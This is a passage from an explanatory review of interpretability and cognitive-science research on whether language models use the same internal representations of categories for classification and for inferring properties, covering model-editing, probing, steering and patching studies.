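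It is also unclear whether the subspace holds the fact that corgis are dogs or just the two words. Geiger and colleagues met this problem with BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, and swaps succeeded 100% of the time. But a second rotation could split it into two parts, one for each word, with a success rate of up to 98%. The network apparently stored "taxi" and "car" together and computed their relation later. In a network that judged whether two objects are identical, they could not split the subspace for the judgement in this way.

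Rodriguez and colleagues don't report such a check. If their subspace held "dogs" and "corgis" as separate words, swapping both would still change the answer, and the model would use the fact that corgis are dogs in a later step.

Researchers have also disputed whether a successful swap shows what a model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that a subspace can combine one direction that varies with the property of interest but doesn't affect the output with another that could affect the output but is normally dormant. The swap then works by pushing the dormant direction to unusual values. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the developers of DAS, argues that even good explanations can count as illusions under the earlier paper's definition, and that the examples resulted from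 how the critics trained and evaluated their subspaces. The disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". Still, it seems right that researchers should check whether the values they put into a subspace are ones the model ordinarily produces there.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested only one hypothesis, and comparing it with a rival would also be useful. The rival could be that the model checks whether corgis are similar enough to dogs, which would predict a different answer after many of the swaps. Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Interpretability at Scale*, where they tested four hypotheses about how the model Alpaca decides whether a price lies between two limits. Two had success rates at or above the model's own accuracy of 85%, while the other two reached only about 72%.

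Information about membership is probably available in many parts of a model. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes to detect when one word is more general or more specific than another. Accuracy at the best layer was only 2 to 7 percentage points above the average over all layers, so no single layer seems to be essential. The study didn't test inferences, so a model might not use most of this information to infer whether corgis are daxable.

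A model can also get better at using its knowledge of category membership without gaining more of that knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared text-only language models with versions that had received further training on pictures. The versions trained on pictures often did better on text questions that depend on which things belong to which categories, but tests of the taxonomic knowledge itself found no significant difference. The models did differ in how they represented questions about related categories compared with questions about unrelated ones. So a model that fails to pass a property from dogs to corgis may still have the information that corgis are dogs.

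### Changing what something is

Another approach is to change the category a model assigns to something and test whether the properties it assigns change too. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 such changes to Llama-2 7B, for example by making it complete "A labrador is a type of" with "cow". The changes covered animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments, and none of them mentioned properties. If the model infers the properties of labradors from their category, it should now output that labradors moo instead of bark, but still that they have four legs.

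Powell and colleagues tried three methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new statement. Rank-one model editing (ROME) makes a targeted change to the model's weights. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and instructs the model to imagine that a labrador is a kind of cow. They also gave 19 people this instruction and the same multiple-choice questions as the model.

| | New category accepted | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay the same |
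|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | not tested | 86% | 91% |

Fine-tuning nearly always changed the category, but the model then chose the right new properties no more often than chance (about 25%). ROME did better. In some of its failures the category hadn't changed either, but these cases don't explain most of the gap. If the model was right 14% of the time in those cases, as it was before editing, it must have been right about half the time in the rest.

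This is limited evidence that categorisation and induction use separate representations. The edit changed how the model categorises labradors without changing what it infers about them, but the test of the category used the same sentence as the edit. Fine-tuning may have taught the model only to write "cow" after "A labrador is a type of". The evidence would be stronger if the model also classified labradors as cows in differently worded questions, or chose "labrador" when it had to pick out the cow from a list.

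The properties are also a problem because they are familiar. Llama-2 was trained on many statements that labradors bark, and it can recall this without using the fact that they are dogs. An edit to the category would leave that memory in place. Consistent with this explanation, edits worked slightly better on less common examples such as the Pekingese, which appear less often in the training text. With ROME, 45% of the properties changed correctly for less common examples and 40% for common ones. People didn't show this difference.

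Using the invented property from the corgi experiments would avoid the problem. After editing the model to classify labradors as cows, a researcher could tell it that cows are daxable and ask whether labradors are. A yes would show that the edit had changed a representation the model uses to pass properties from a category to its members, even if the model still answered that labradors bark.

It isn't always obvious which properties should change. Someone who learns that labradors are cows might conclude that some cows bark. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* argues that deciding what else to revise after accepting a new fact is an old, unsolved problem in philosophy. This matters less in TAXI, because people gave the expected answer 86% of the time.

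TAXI does not seem to have been replicated on newer models, but tests of related kinds of editing have given similar results. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that existing editing methods work poorly when models have to reason about concepts related to an edited one. In *SUIT* (2025), three methods were used to make 100 changes to facts about well-known people and things. The models then correctly answered only 19% to 26% of questions about what logically followed. These edits were not changes of category, so they are only indirect evidence about labradors and cows.

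Other researchers have edited the category instead of its members. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset for changing a model's definition of a category, such as "publisher", and testing whether the model still counts the same things as members. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that after ROME changed the definition, the model mostly continued to recognise the original members. Similarly, when TAXI's edits changed a labrador's category, the properties the model gave it often stayed the same.

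Editing methods tend to change how a model continues particular sentences and little else, which is enough to explain both results. Together, the results look like the pair of opposite effects that would support separate representations. But before treating them as evidence about representations, researchers would need an edit that spreads widely within one use of a category without affecting the other.

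### Properties that belong to the kind

Not every property of a category should pass to its members in the same way. A dog barks because it is a dog, but it wears a collar because somebody put one on it. Psychologists call barking a principled property and wearing a collar a statistical one. A principled property can be rarer than a statistical one, so the difference isn't just how common they are. The invented word "daxable" doesn't indicate which kind of property it names, so the experiments with corgis can't show whether models treat the two kinds differently.

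Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, asked 84 people to rate how true 208 statements about people, animals and objects were, on a scale from −3 to 3, both as plain statements and with the category given as the reason. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. The score for airplanes having passengers fell further, from 1.8 to 0.6. People still rated the "because" statements differently for properties like having wings than for properties like having passengers after the researchers controlled for how common each property was.

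Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction between principled and statistical properties from associations, because sentences about wings and passengers have the same form. Hu and colleagues tested six older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, for the distinction by measuring how similar each model's representation of a word was to its representation of a property. The representation of "airplane" was more similar to those of principled properties than to those of statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for how common the properties were.

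They could ask GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the "because" question directly. After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5's answers barely differed between the two kinds of property, but GPT-4's clearly did. The correlation between a model's results and people's "because" ratings was 0.21 to 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is meaningful because both answered the same questions. The comparison with the older models is weaker because it relies on the similarity between two representations, which is a crude substitute for a judgement about why something is true. A model could have the relevant information in a form that this measure misses. GPT-4 is now an old model too, so we can infer little from its success about the limits of current ones.

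GPT-4's answers don't establish Hu and colleagues' suggestion that language alone can give a model sophisticated causal models of categories and their properties. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and the model's training to answer questions may have helped. A model could also learn which properties people explain by category from the many texts containing such explanations, without learning how wings keep an airplane in the air.

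A more direct test of induction would use new properties of both kinds. A researcher could tell a model that every dog's body produces a certain enzyme, and that most dogs have a certain chemical on their fur because of a popular shampoo. The model should infer that corgis living wild on an island have the enzyme, but not that they have the chemical. The researcher could then swap the subspace for "corgis are dogs" while the model answers each question. If the distinction affects the model's inferences, the swap should greatly change its answer about the enzyme and barely change its answer about the chemical.

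## Whether a model's answers about a category agree across tasks

When Powell and colleagues edited a model to classify labradors as cows, its answers about labradors' properties often failed to change. Researchers can look for similar mismatches in an unedited model, by asking it about the same categories in several ways and comparing its answers. This method needs no access to activations, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. But it compares only outputs, and the same outputs can come from one representation or several.

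### Typicality in membership and in induction

In people, typicality affects both judgements of category membership and inductions. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) tested for both effects in the same language models, using the same items. The 565 items came from ten categories, such as birds, tools and sports. In a 1975 study by Eleanor Rosch, 209 people had rated how good an example of its category each item was.

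To test membership, Misra and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to "bird" after "A robin is a". To test induction, they gave the model a premise such as "Robins can dax" and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". This inference goes from a member to its category, the reverse of the experiments with corgis.

After a premise containing "can dax", a model tends to repeat the phrase whatever the subject. To control for this, Misra and colleagues also measured how readily each model assigned the property to an unrelated category, and to the right category when the premise's words were shuffled. These two measures explained 43% of the variation in the induction scores, and they removed this effect before comparing the scores with people's ratings.

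The correlations with human typicality ratings were modest, at 0.24 to 0.41 for membership and 0.27 to 0.45 for induction. Some of the smaller models did little better on membership than a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four, so part of the membership result may reflect how often phrases like "a robin is a bird" occur in text. The program could not produce the induction result, because the word "robins" is too far back for it to use.

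Misra and colleagues didn't calculate whether the models that did well on membership also did well on induction, but their findings about size suggest the link was moderate at best. Leaving aside one family of models, size had a correlation of 0.82 with how well models matched people on membership. Size made almost no difference to induction. If its correlation with induction was zero, the membership and induction scores could correlate at no more than √(1 − 0.82²), or about 0.57, across the same models.

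For a single model, the published figures say even less. If its membership scores correlate with the human ratings at a and its induction scores at b, the correlation between its own two sets of scores can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a and b both at 0.4, the range is from −0.68 to 1, so the model could rank birds identically in the two tests or in largely opposite orders. To find out, one would have to compare the model's two scores for each item with each other, rather than comparing each score with people's ratings.

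The probability of a word is also only a rough measure of whether a model classifies something as a member of a category. A model might give "bird" a low probability after "A penguin is a" because "flightless" is a more likely next word, and still treat penguins as birds in every other way.

The models in this study date from 2020 or earlier. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested newer ones on typicality in Italian, by checking whether the sentence "X is a type of Y" was more predictable to them when X was a member people often name than when it was one they rarely name. Llama 3.1 70B did best, and its accuracy was almost 20% higher for pairs whose members differed a lot in how readily people name them than for pairs whose members differed little. Llama 3.2 3B was right only 47% to 61% of the time (guessing would give 50%). There was no matching test of induction,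 so the results can't show whether typicality and induction have become more closely linked.

Han and colleagues instead tested only induction. They gave people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked which argument was stronger. The 792 pairs covered eleven of the regularities that the similarity-coverage model explains. GPT-3.5 did poorly on many of them, while GPT-4 mostly matched people. GPT-4's one notable failure was on arguments that get weaker when a premise is added. For example, people think bees are likely to share a property of flies, but less likely if orangutans have it too, presumably because the property then doesn't seem specific to insects.

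GPT-4 had almost certainly learned that flies and bees are insects and orangutans are not. Its failure therefore more likely came from how it used category membership than from what it had learned about it, as with Sloman's participants. Both GPT models are now obsolete, and the comparison is mainly useful as a record of how much changed between the two versions.

### Comparing maps of similarity

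Instead of comparing scores on two tests, researchers can use each task to work out which things a model treats as similar, and then compare the results. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, did this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

- listing the properties of each thing, then answering yes or no to whether each thing has each property on the combined list
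- choosing which of two things is more similar to a third
- rating how similar two things are on a scale from 1 to 7

From each task they built a three-dimensional map with similar things close together. To compare two maps, they shifted, turned and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variation in one the other accounts for. The human lists of properties came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the human data for the other tasks came from workers in the United States.

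| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Properties and ratings | 84% | less than 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | less than 50% |

People's maps agreed well across tasks, languages and participants. GPT-3's three maps agreed less, even though they all came from one model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use a common core of knowledge in all three tasks. They argue that GPT-3 may have no such core because a transformer's representation of a word depends on the text around it.

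However, most of the gap comes from the ratings. GPT-3's map from properties accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings but less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own ratings. So the model had information about similarity that would have produced ratings fairly close to people's, but did not use it when asked for a number. Another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, gave ratings that did not even separate tools from reptiles.

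GPT-3's lists of properties show the same problem on a smaller scale. They contained 786 pairings of a thing with a property, but when Suresh and colleagues asked about every possible pairing, GPT-3 answered yes to 7,845, about ten times as many. Some of these answers may have been wrong, but the map based on them matched people's much better than the map based on the lists. The absence of a property from a list was evidently poor evidence that GPT-3 lacked the information.

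The high agreement between people's maps is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the maps separated tools sharply from reptiles and showed much less structure within each group. Of the 435 possible pairs, 225 consist of a tool and a reptile, so maps from two tasks could agree closely just because both keep the groups apart. None of the tasks involved extending a new property, so GPT-3's inconsistency is little evidence about induction in particular.

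*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) has since compared tasks on a much larger scale, using 5,000 common nouns and eight newer models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. In one task, the model saw a word with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. In the other, it saw only the word and produced five associations. The researchers used the similarity of the model's responses in each task to measure how similar any two nouns are, and compared both measures with the similarity of the model's activations.

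The choices matched the activations substantially better than the free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the form of the data. A model might answer "corgi" with "queen", "short" and "Wales", and "terrier" with "small", "hunting" and "bark". The lists share no words, so "corgi" and "terrier" look unrelated. In the choice task, the model has to consider both words alongside the same thousands of nouns, so its choices will probably overlap. A researcher who compared only the answers from the two tasks might conclude that the model organises nouns differently for each task, when free association reveals less about how it organises them.

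A model's answers on two tasks can also disagree because it interprets a question differently from how the researcher meant it. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people matched "cat" with "meow" and language models matched it with "rat". The paper cautions that the examples are few. Both answers are reasonable, because "similar" can mean being the same type of thing or going together. If a model took the word one way when choosing and the other way when rating, its maps would differ even if it had only one body of knowledge about cats.

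Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, give some reason to think that language models may have a stable core. They showed Llama 3 70B up to 120 descriptions paired with their words, then gave it another description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. The concepts were arranged in much the same way in the model's activations whichever examples it saw. With 24 examples, the arrangement correlated at 0.97 with the one produced by 120.

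Xu and colleagues then used these activations to predict human judgements. Similarity between activations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The activations also correctly predicted 52% of people's choices about which of three things was the odd one out, where guessing would give 33%. They grouped things into categories more clearly than the older method did.

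This is decent evidence that activations from one task contain information useful for several others. But the researchers computed the predictions directly from the activations, so the model may not use the same information when asked to rate or categorise. They also varied the examples but not the task, whereas Suresh and colleagues found the largest disagreements when the task changed.

### Defining a concept and applying it

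A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams rely on regularities like this. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. If language models misunderstand the concept in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding it.

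"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f* on every question in S but differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

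Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it was or wasn't an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

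After correctly defining a concept, models had an average "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for judging examples of it and 0.40 each for producing and editing examples. The rate for judging is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1. The models therefore got about 28% of the judging questions wrong, and 40% of the producing and editing questions. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It then halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the one for judging.

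The post's other criticisms are stronger. The study didn't measure a human baseline, and students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but these don't show how often people would make mistakes on the whole set. The post also questions the material on psychological biases, 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Even so, the post's author doubts that people would make mistakes as often as the models did.

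A correct definition followed by a wrong application doesn't show that a model has two representations of the concept, because defining a concept may be easier than applying it. Writing a line that makes sense, fits the metre and rhymes takes more than knowing what a rhyme is, and many people who can recognise a sonnet can't write one. The study also offers few chances to find the opposite pattern, in which a model applies a concept well but defines it wrongly, because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong.

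Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. This comes closer to testing for a shared representation, because it compares two of the model's own answers, whether or not either is right. The answers conflicted in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

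DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way (2% against about 7%), but made more mistakes when editing examples (52% against 36%). R1 may have applied the same wrong idea in each task. It may also have written out the same definition each time and worked from that. Its answers would then agree because of the text it wrote, whether or not the two tasks shared a representation inside the network.

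In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of consistency, because a model that makes a mistake and then correctly marks it wrong counts as a failure.

All these rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The results for reasoning models suggest that newer models may contradict themselves much less, so we can't assume that GPT-4o's 32% holds for language models in general.

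### Why agreement and disagreement are both ambiguous

GPT-3's similarity ratings and the free associations in newer models show how answers can disagree when the information behind them is sound. Conversely, a model could use one representation to classify animals and another to infer their properties, yet still give matching answers because it learned both from the same text. For example, texts that call corgis dogs also tend to describe them as barking and having fur.

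Comparing answers can be misleading, because a model with two representations of a category can answer more consistently across tasks than a model with one. Suppose one model has a single representation of how dog-like each animal is, and its answers in each of two tasks correlate with this representation at 0.7. If the errors in the two tasks are unrelated, the answers will correlate with each other at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Suppose another model has a separate representation for each task, and each correlates at 0.9 with how dog-like the animals appear in its training text. If its answers match these representations exactly, and the representations have nothing else in common, its answers in the two tasks will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

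Repeating each task with different wording can help show whether noise explains the low agreement between tasks. If two versions of each task also correlate at only 0.49, noisy answers could explain it. A standard correction divides the correlation between the tasks by the square root of the product of the correlations within them, which here gives 0.49/0.49 = 1. If the versions of each task correlate at 0.9, the corrected figure is 0.49/0.9, or about 0.54, and noise can't explain the remaining gap. But the correction doesn't account for a task that distorts the answers in the same way every time, as when a model uses only two points of a seven-point scale however the question is worded.

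Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that a model's answers on two tasks have a common source. For example, a model might wrongly classify an obscure lizard as a snake and also expect it to have the hidden properties of snakes. Even then, the source could be an article that called the lizard a snake and described it as having a snake's anatomy.

A researcher could avoid this by inventing animals and training a model on text in which their names and their properties suggest different groups. For example, two of the animals might both be called "wugs", while one of them shares most of its known properties with an animal that isn't a wug. If the names affected only how the model classified the animals, and the known properties affected only which animals it expected to share a new property, this would look like a clear case of separate representations.

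But a single representation could also produce this result if it contained both the names and the properties and each task used a different part. Rumelhart's network works somewhat like this. Behaviour alone can't distinguish it from a network with two separate stores, so doing that requires intervening on the network's internal states.

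## Directions that govern one judgment and not another

In several recent experiments, researchers found an internal direction using one task and then tested it on another. None of these experiments compares categorisation with induction, but they show what such a comparison would have to control for.

### Realised losses and paper losses

People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a realised loss of the same size. An investor whose shares have fallen may gamble to win the money back, but become more cautious after selling them. Economists call this the realisation effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that represents whether a gain or loss is realised, and tested whether it affects how much the model bets.

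The direction is the average layer-18 activation for the realised versions of 756 pairs of prompts minus the average for the paper versions. The realised version scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs about casinos and investments, which asked the model for a decision.

Walsh and Barkett then added the direction to the activations at the last token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength they tried, even when they pushed towards "paper", and the median change was always zero. They also had the model classify the same scenarios as realised or paper. It answered "realised" 14% of the time without steering, 20% when they pushed one way and 12% when they pushed the other.

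The experiment doesn't show that the direction controls either the classification or the wager. The changes in classification amount to about 38 and 13 scenarios out of 648, and the model's accuracy stayed between 51% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The classification test also used a slightly different direction, calculated from all the prompts, and some of its prompts contained the instruction twice.

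The result for wagers has weaknesses too. Walsh and Barkett argue that the steering can't have been too weak, because pushing the other way would then have reversed the effect. But a reversed effect would have been just as hard to detect. They also tried only one strength towards "paper", a third of the largest they tried towards "realised". And they didn't include a direction that does change wagers, which would have shown that an intervention at this layer and token can change them at all.

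The experiment is still a good example of information that a probe can read but the model barely uses. The direction ranked the two versions of a scenario correctly four times out of five, while the model's answers hardly distinguished them.

### A changed representation or a changed readout

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined a similar gap and tried to locate its cause. He asked six openly available models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, before and after post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. He measured sensitivity as

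d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and gives a d′ of 0. An AUC of 0.83 gives about 1.35, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1, which means that the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

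Probes on the models' activations separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it. Post-training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. A general preference for answering "human" can't explain the below-chance results, because it would lower every text's AI score equally and leave the order of the texts unchanged.

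Post-training could have changed how the models represent the text, or it could have changed the readout, the later computation that turns this representation into an answer. To separate these possibilities, Laubrock combined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. He compared base models with their versions after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

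Stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. If training had changed only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers should determine how well the hybrid does. In the model Apertus, d′ for the textbook summaries was 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. So the lower layers mattered most, although both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, which suggests that stitching itself affects the score.

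Stitching doesn't show which part of the prompt matters. For that, Laubrock used patching, which copies the activations at chosen tokens and one layer from one checkpoint into the other. In his prompts the question came after the text. If copying the activations for the text carries the change across, training has altered how the model represents the text. If the change comes across only with the activations for the question and the answer cue, it looks like a change in readout. These are the values of d′ for Apertus when he patched layer 16:

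| Activations replaced | Fine-tuned model with base activations | Base model with fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| Text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Question and answer cue | 0.41 | −0.42 |

The table's result, which suggests a changed readout, depends on the layer. Between layers 2 and 12, patching only the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base model lowered its score to between 0.21 and 0.33, so the representation of the text had also changed. In OLMo 2, the other model he patched for this task, patching the text made no difference at any layer. By layer 16, the tokens after the text already contain a lot of information from it, so patching them shows where the difference between the checkpoints is at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

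Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly before and after fine-tuning, but the base models' answers scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest possible value. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 into the base model produced 82% of the improvement, so training had changed the representation into a form that the base model's upper layers could already use. The probe's accuracy could not show this change because it was already perfect. In Apertus, the statement's activations produced at most 23% of the improvement.

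Laubrock also tested whether training data can change a readout directly. He added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a small fine-tuning run for OLMo 2. This raised d′ on the newspaper articles to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random, while the results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. But on the chat messages, the correct labels lowered d′ to −0.58. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, and the fine-tuned model's answers correlated with the probe's scores at 0.68. The training apparently made the model's answers depend on information it already represented, even where that information was misleading.

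Each of these experiments tests a single use of a representation. Authorship and truth are different properties, and Laubrock didn't check whether a change that affected one judgment affected another. But patching between checkpoints could help explain why fine-tuning taught Llama-2 to call a labrador a cow without changing the properties it attributed to labradors. A researcher could copy the activations for "labrador" from the fine-tuned model into the original. If the original then completed "A labrador is a type of" with "cow", fine-tuning would have changed the representation of labradors. If the original gave that answer only when the researcher copied the activations for "is a type of", fine-tuning would have changed little more than how the model completes that phrase.

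### One direction for good, true and yes

Some directions affect many judgments at once. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. They found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variance, and scores along it correlated with the model's answers at 0.89.

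Steering along the direction also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines, how it answered questions about alphabetical order and general facts, and which side it took in open-ended arguments. Steering changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.80) but had no detectable effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana" (slope 0.03). When the model reasoned before answering, the reasoning often changed to support the steered answer. For instance, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h".

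That makes six tasks, counting the original one, more than most studies of a single direction include. The control with neutral words is also useful because it shows that steering doesn't disturb every choice. But all six tasks involve approving of something or agreeing with it, so Lu and colleagues call the direction the valence-assent axis and interpret it as representing both what is good and what is true.

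They also report that scores on this axis correlate at 0.995 with scores on a direction derived from true and false statements about the alphabet. But if two directions both separate the true statements widely from the false ones, their scores will correlate strongly even if the directions are quite different. The steering results are better evidence that the tasks have something in common.

One of their examples is the question of whether toads are frogs. When they steered the model towards "no", it explained how toads differ from frogs, and when they steered it towards "yes", it cited how toads are classified. Steering towards "yes" would probably also make a model more likely to agree that corgis are dogs and that corgis have a hormone that dogs have. It might even make the model more likely to agree that teapots have the hormone. Two judgments can therefore change together because both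 answer yes-or-no questions, even if the model uses a separate representation of dogs for each.

### A workspace of words

The broadest evidence for sharing comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of representations that many of its computations can use. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

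They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

which measures how a small change in the activations at token t affects the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one, t′. The average runs over many tokens and a thousand texts, so that it reflects the general effect of a change and not its effect in one context. Multiplying J by the table of numbers that turns the last layer's activations into word scores gives one vector for each word in the vocabulary.

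Gurnee and colleagues tested these vectors by measuring how much of each of two words' vectors the activations contained, then swapping the two amounts. If the vectors for "France" and "China" were at right angles, and the activations contained 3 units of the first and 1 of the second, the swap would leave 1 unit of the first and 3 of the second, with everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for France's capital, language or continent, the same swap produced the answer for China.

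They tried this with countries, animals, months and number words, using four questions for each, such as a country's capital or continent, so they tested any one vector on at most four uses. Out of 192 swaps, 76 made the new answer the most likely one, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Every question asks for a fact that the model already knows, and swapping France for China replaces one individual thing with another in the same category.

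Another experiment found uses that a swap did not affect. The model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks, while Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
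| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether another language intrudes | Yes | Yes |

Over eight passages, the answers to the first two tasks almost always changed to match the swap, while the answers to the other two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" was about equally detectable in all four tasks, so again the model did not always need a representation that could be read from it. But the swap did not change the passage itself, which the model could use to continue in Spanish. The experiment also produced no intervention that changed the language of the continuation and left the naming intact.

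When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active of these vectors at each token, the model could still classify sentiment and pick the odd one out, but it did much worse at completing analogies and at questions that need an unstated intermediate step. This could mean that the removal damaged inference and spared categorisation. But the impaired tasks may simply be harder, and most of them require the model to produce its own answer, while the others let it choose an answer or copy one from a text. The researchers also removed whichever vectors were most active, so the experiment can't show what would happen to either ability if the model lost only its information about dogs.

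Still, one of their controls would be useful in a study of categories. They estimated the direction for an unstated intermediate step, such as "China", without using the word vectors, then split it into two parts, a combination of those vectors and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although it explained only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the first part at its original value. Without this last step, the remainder would have seemed to have a large effect on the answers by itself.

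### A two-way test

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) comes closest to the test needed for categorisation and induction. Steele and colleagues gave small language models texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief or the past. They used distributed alignment search, the method Rodriguez and colleagues applied to "daxable", to find a subspace that controls which colour the model gives. A subspace trained on one kind of context mostly worked for the others, with transfer scores of 0.71 to 0.89 across three models.

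In a separate task, a rule determined who should receive an object of a given colour. A subspace trained to control the model's conclusion about the recipient was separable from one that controlled the colour it reported. The same method found sharing in another comparison. It is reassuring that it doesn't always find sharing, because then it couldn't distinguish shared representations from separate ones. But in this task the text supplies both the colour and the rule, and the model doesn't have to categorise the object or guess a hidden property from what it knows about a category.

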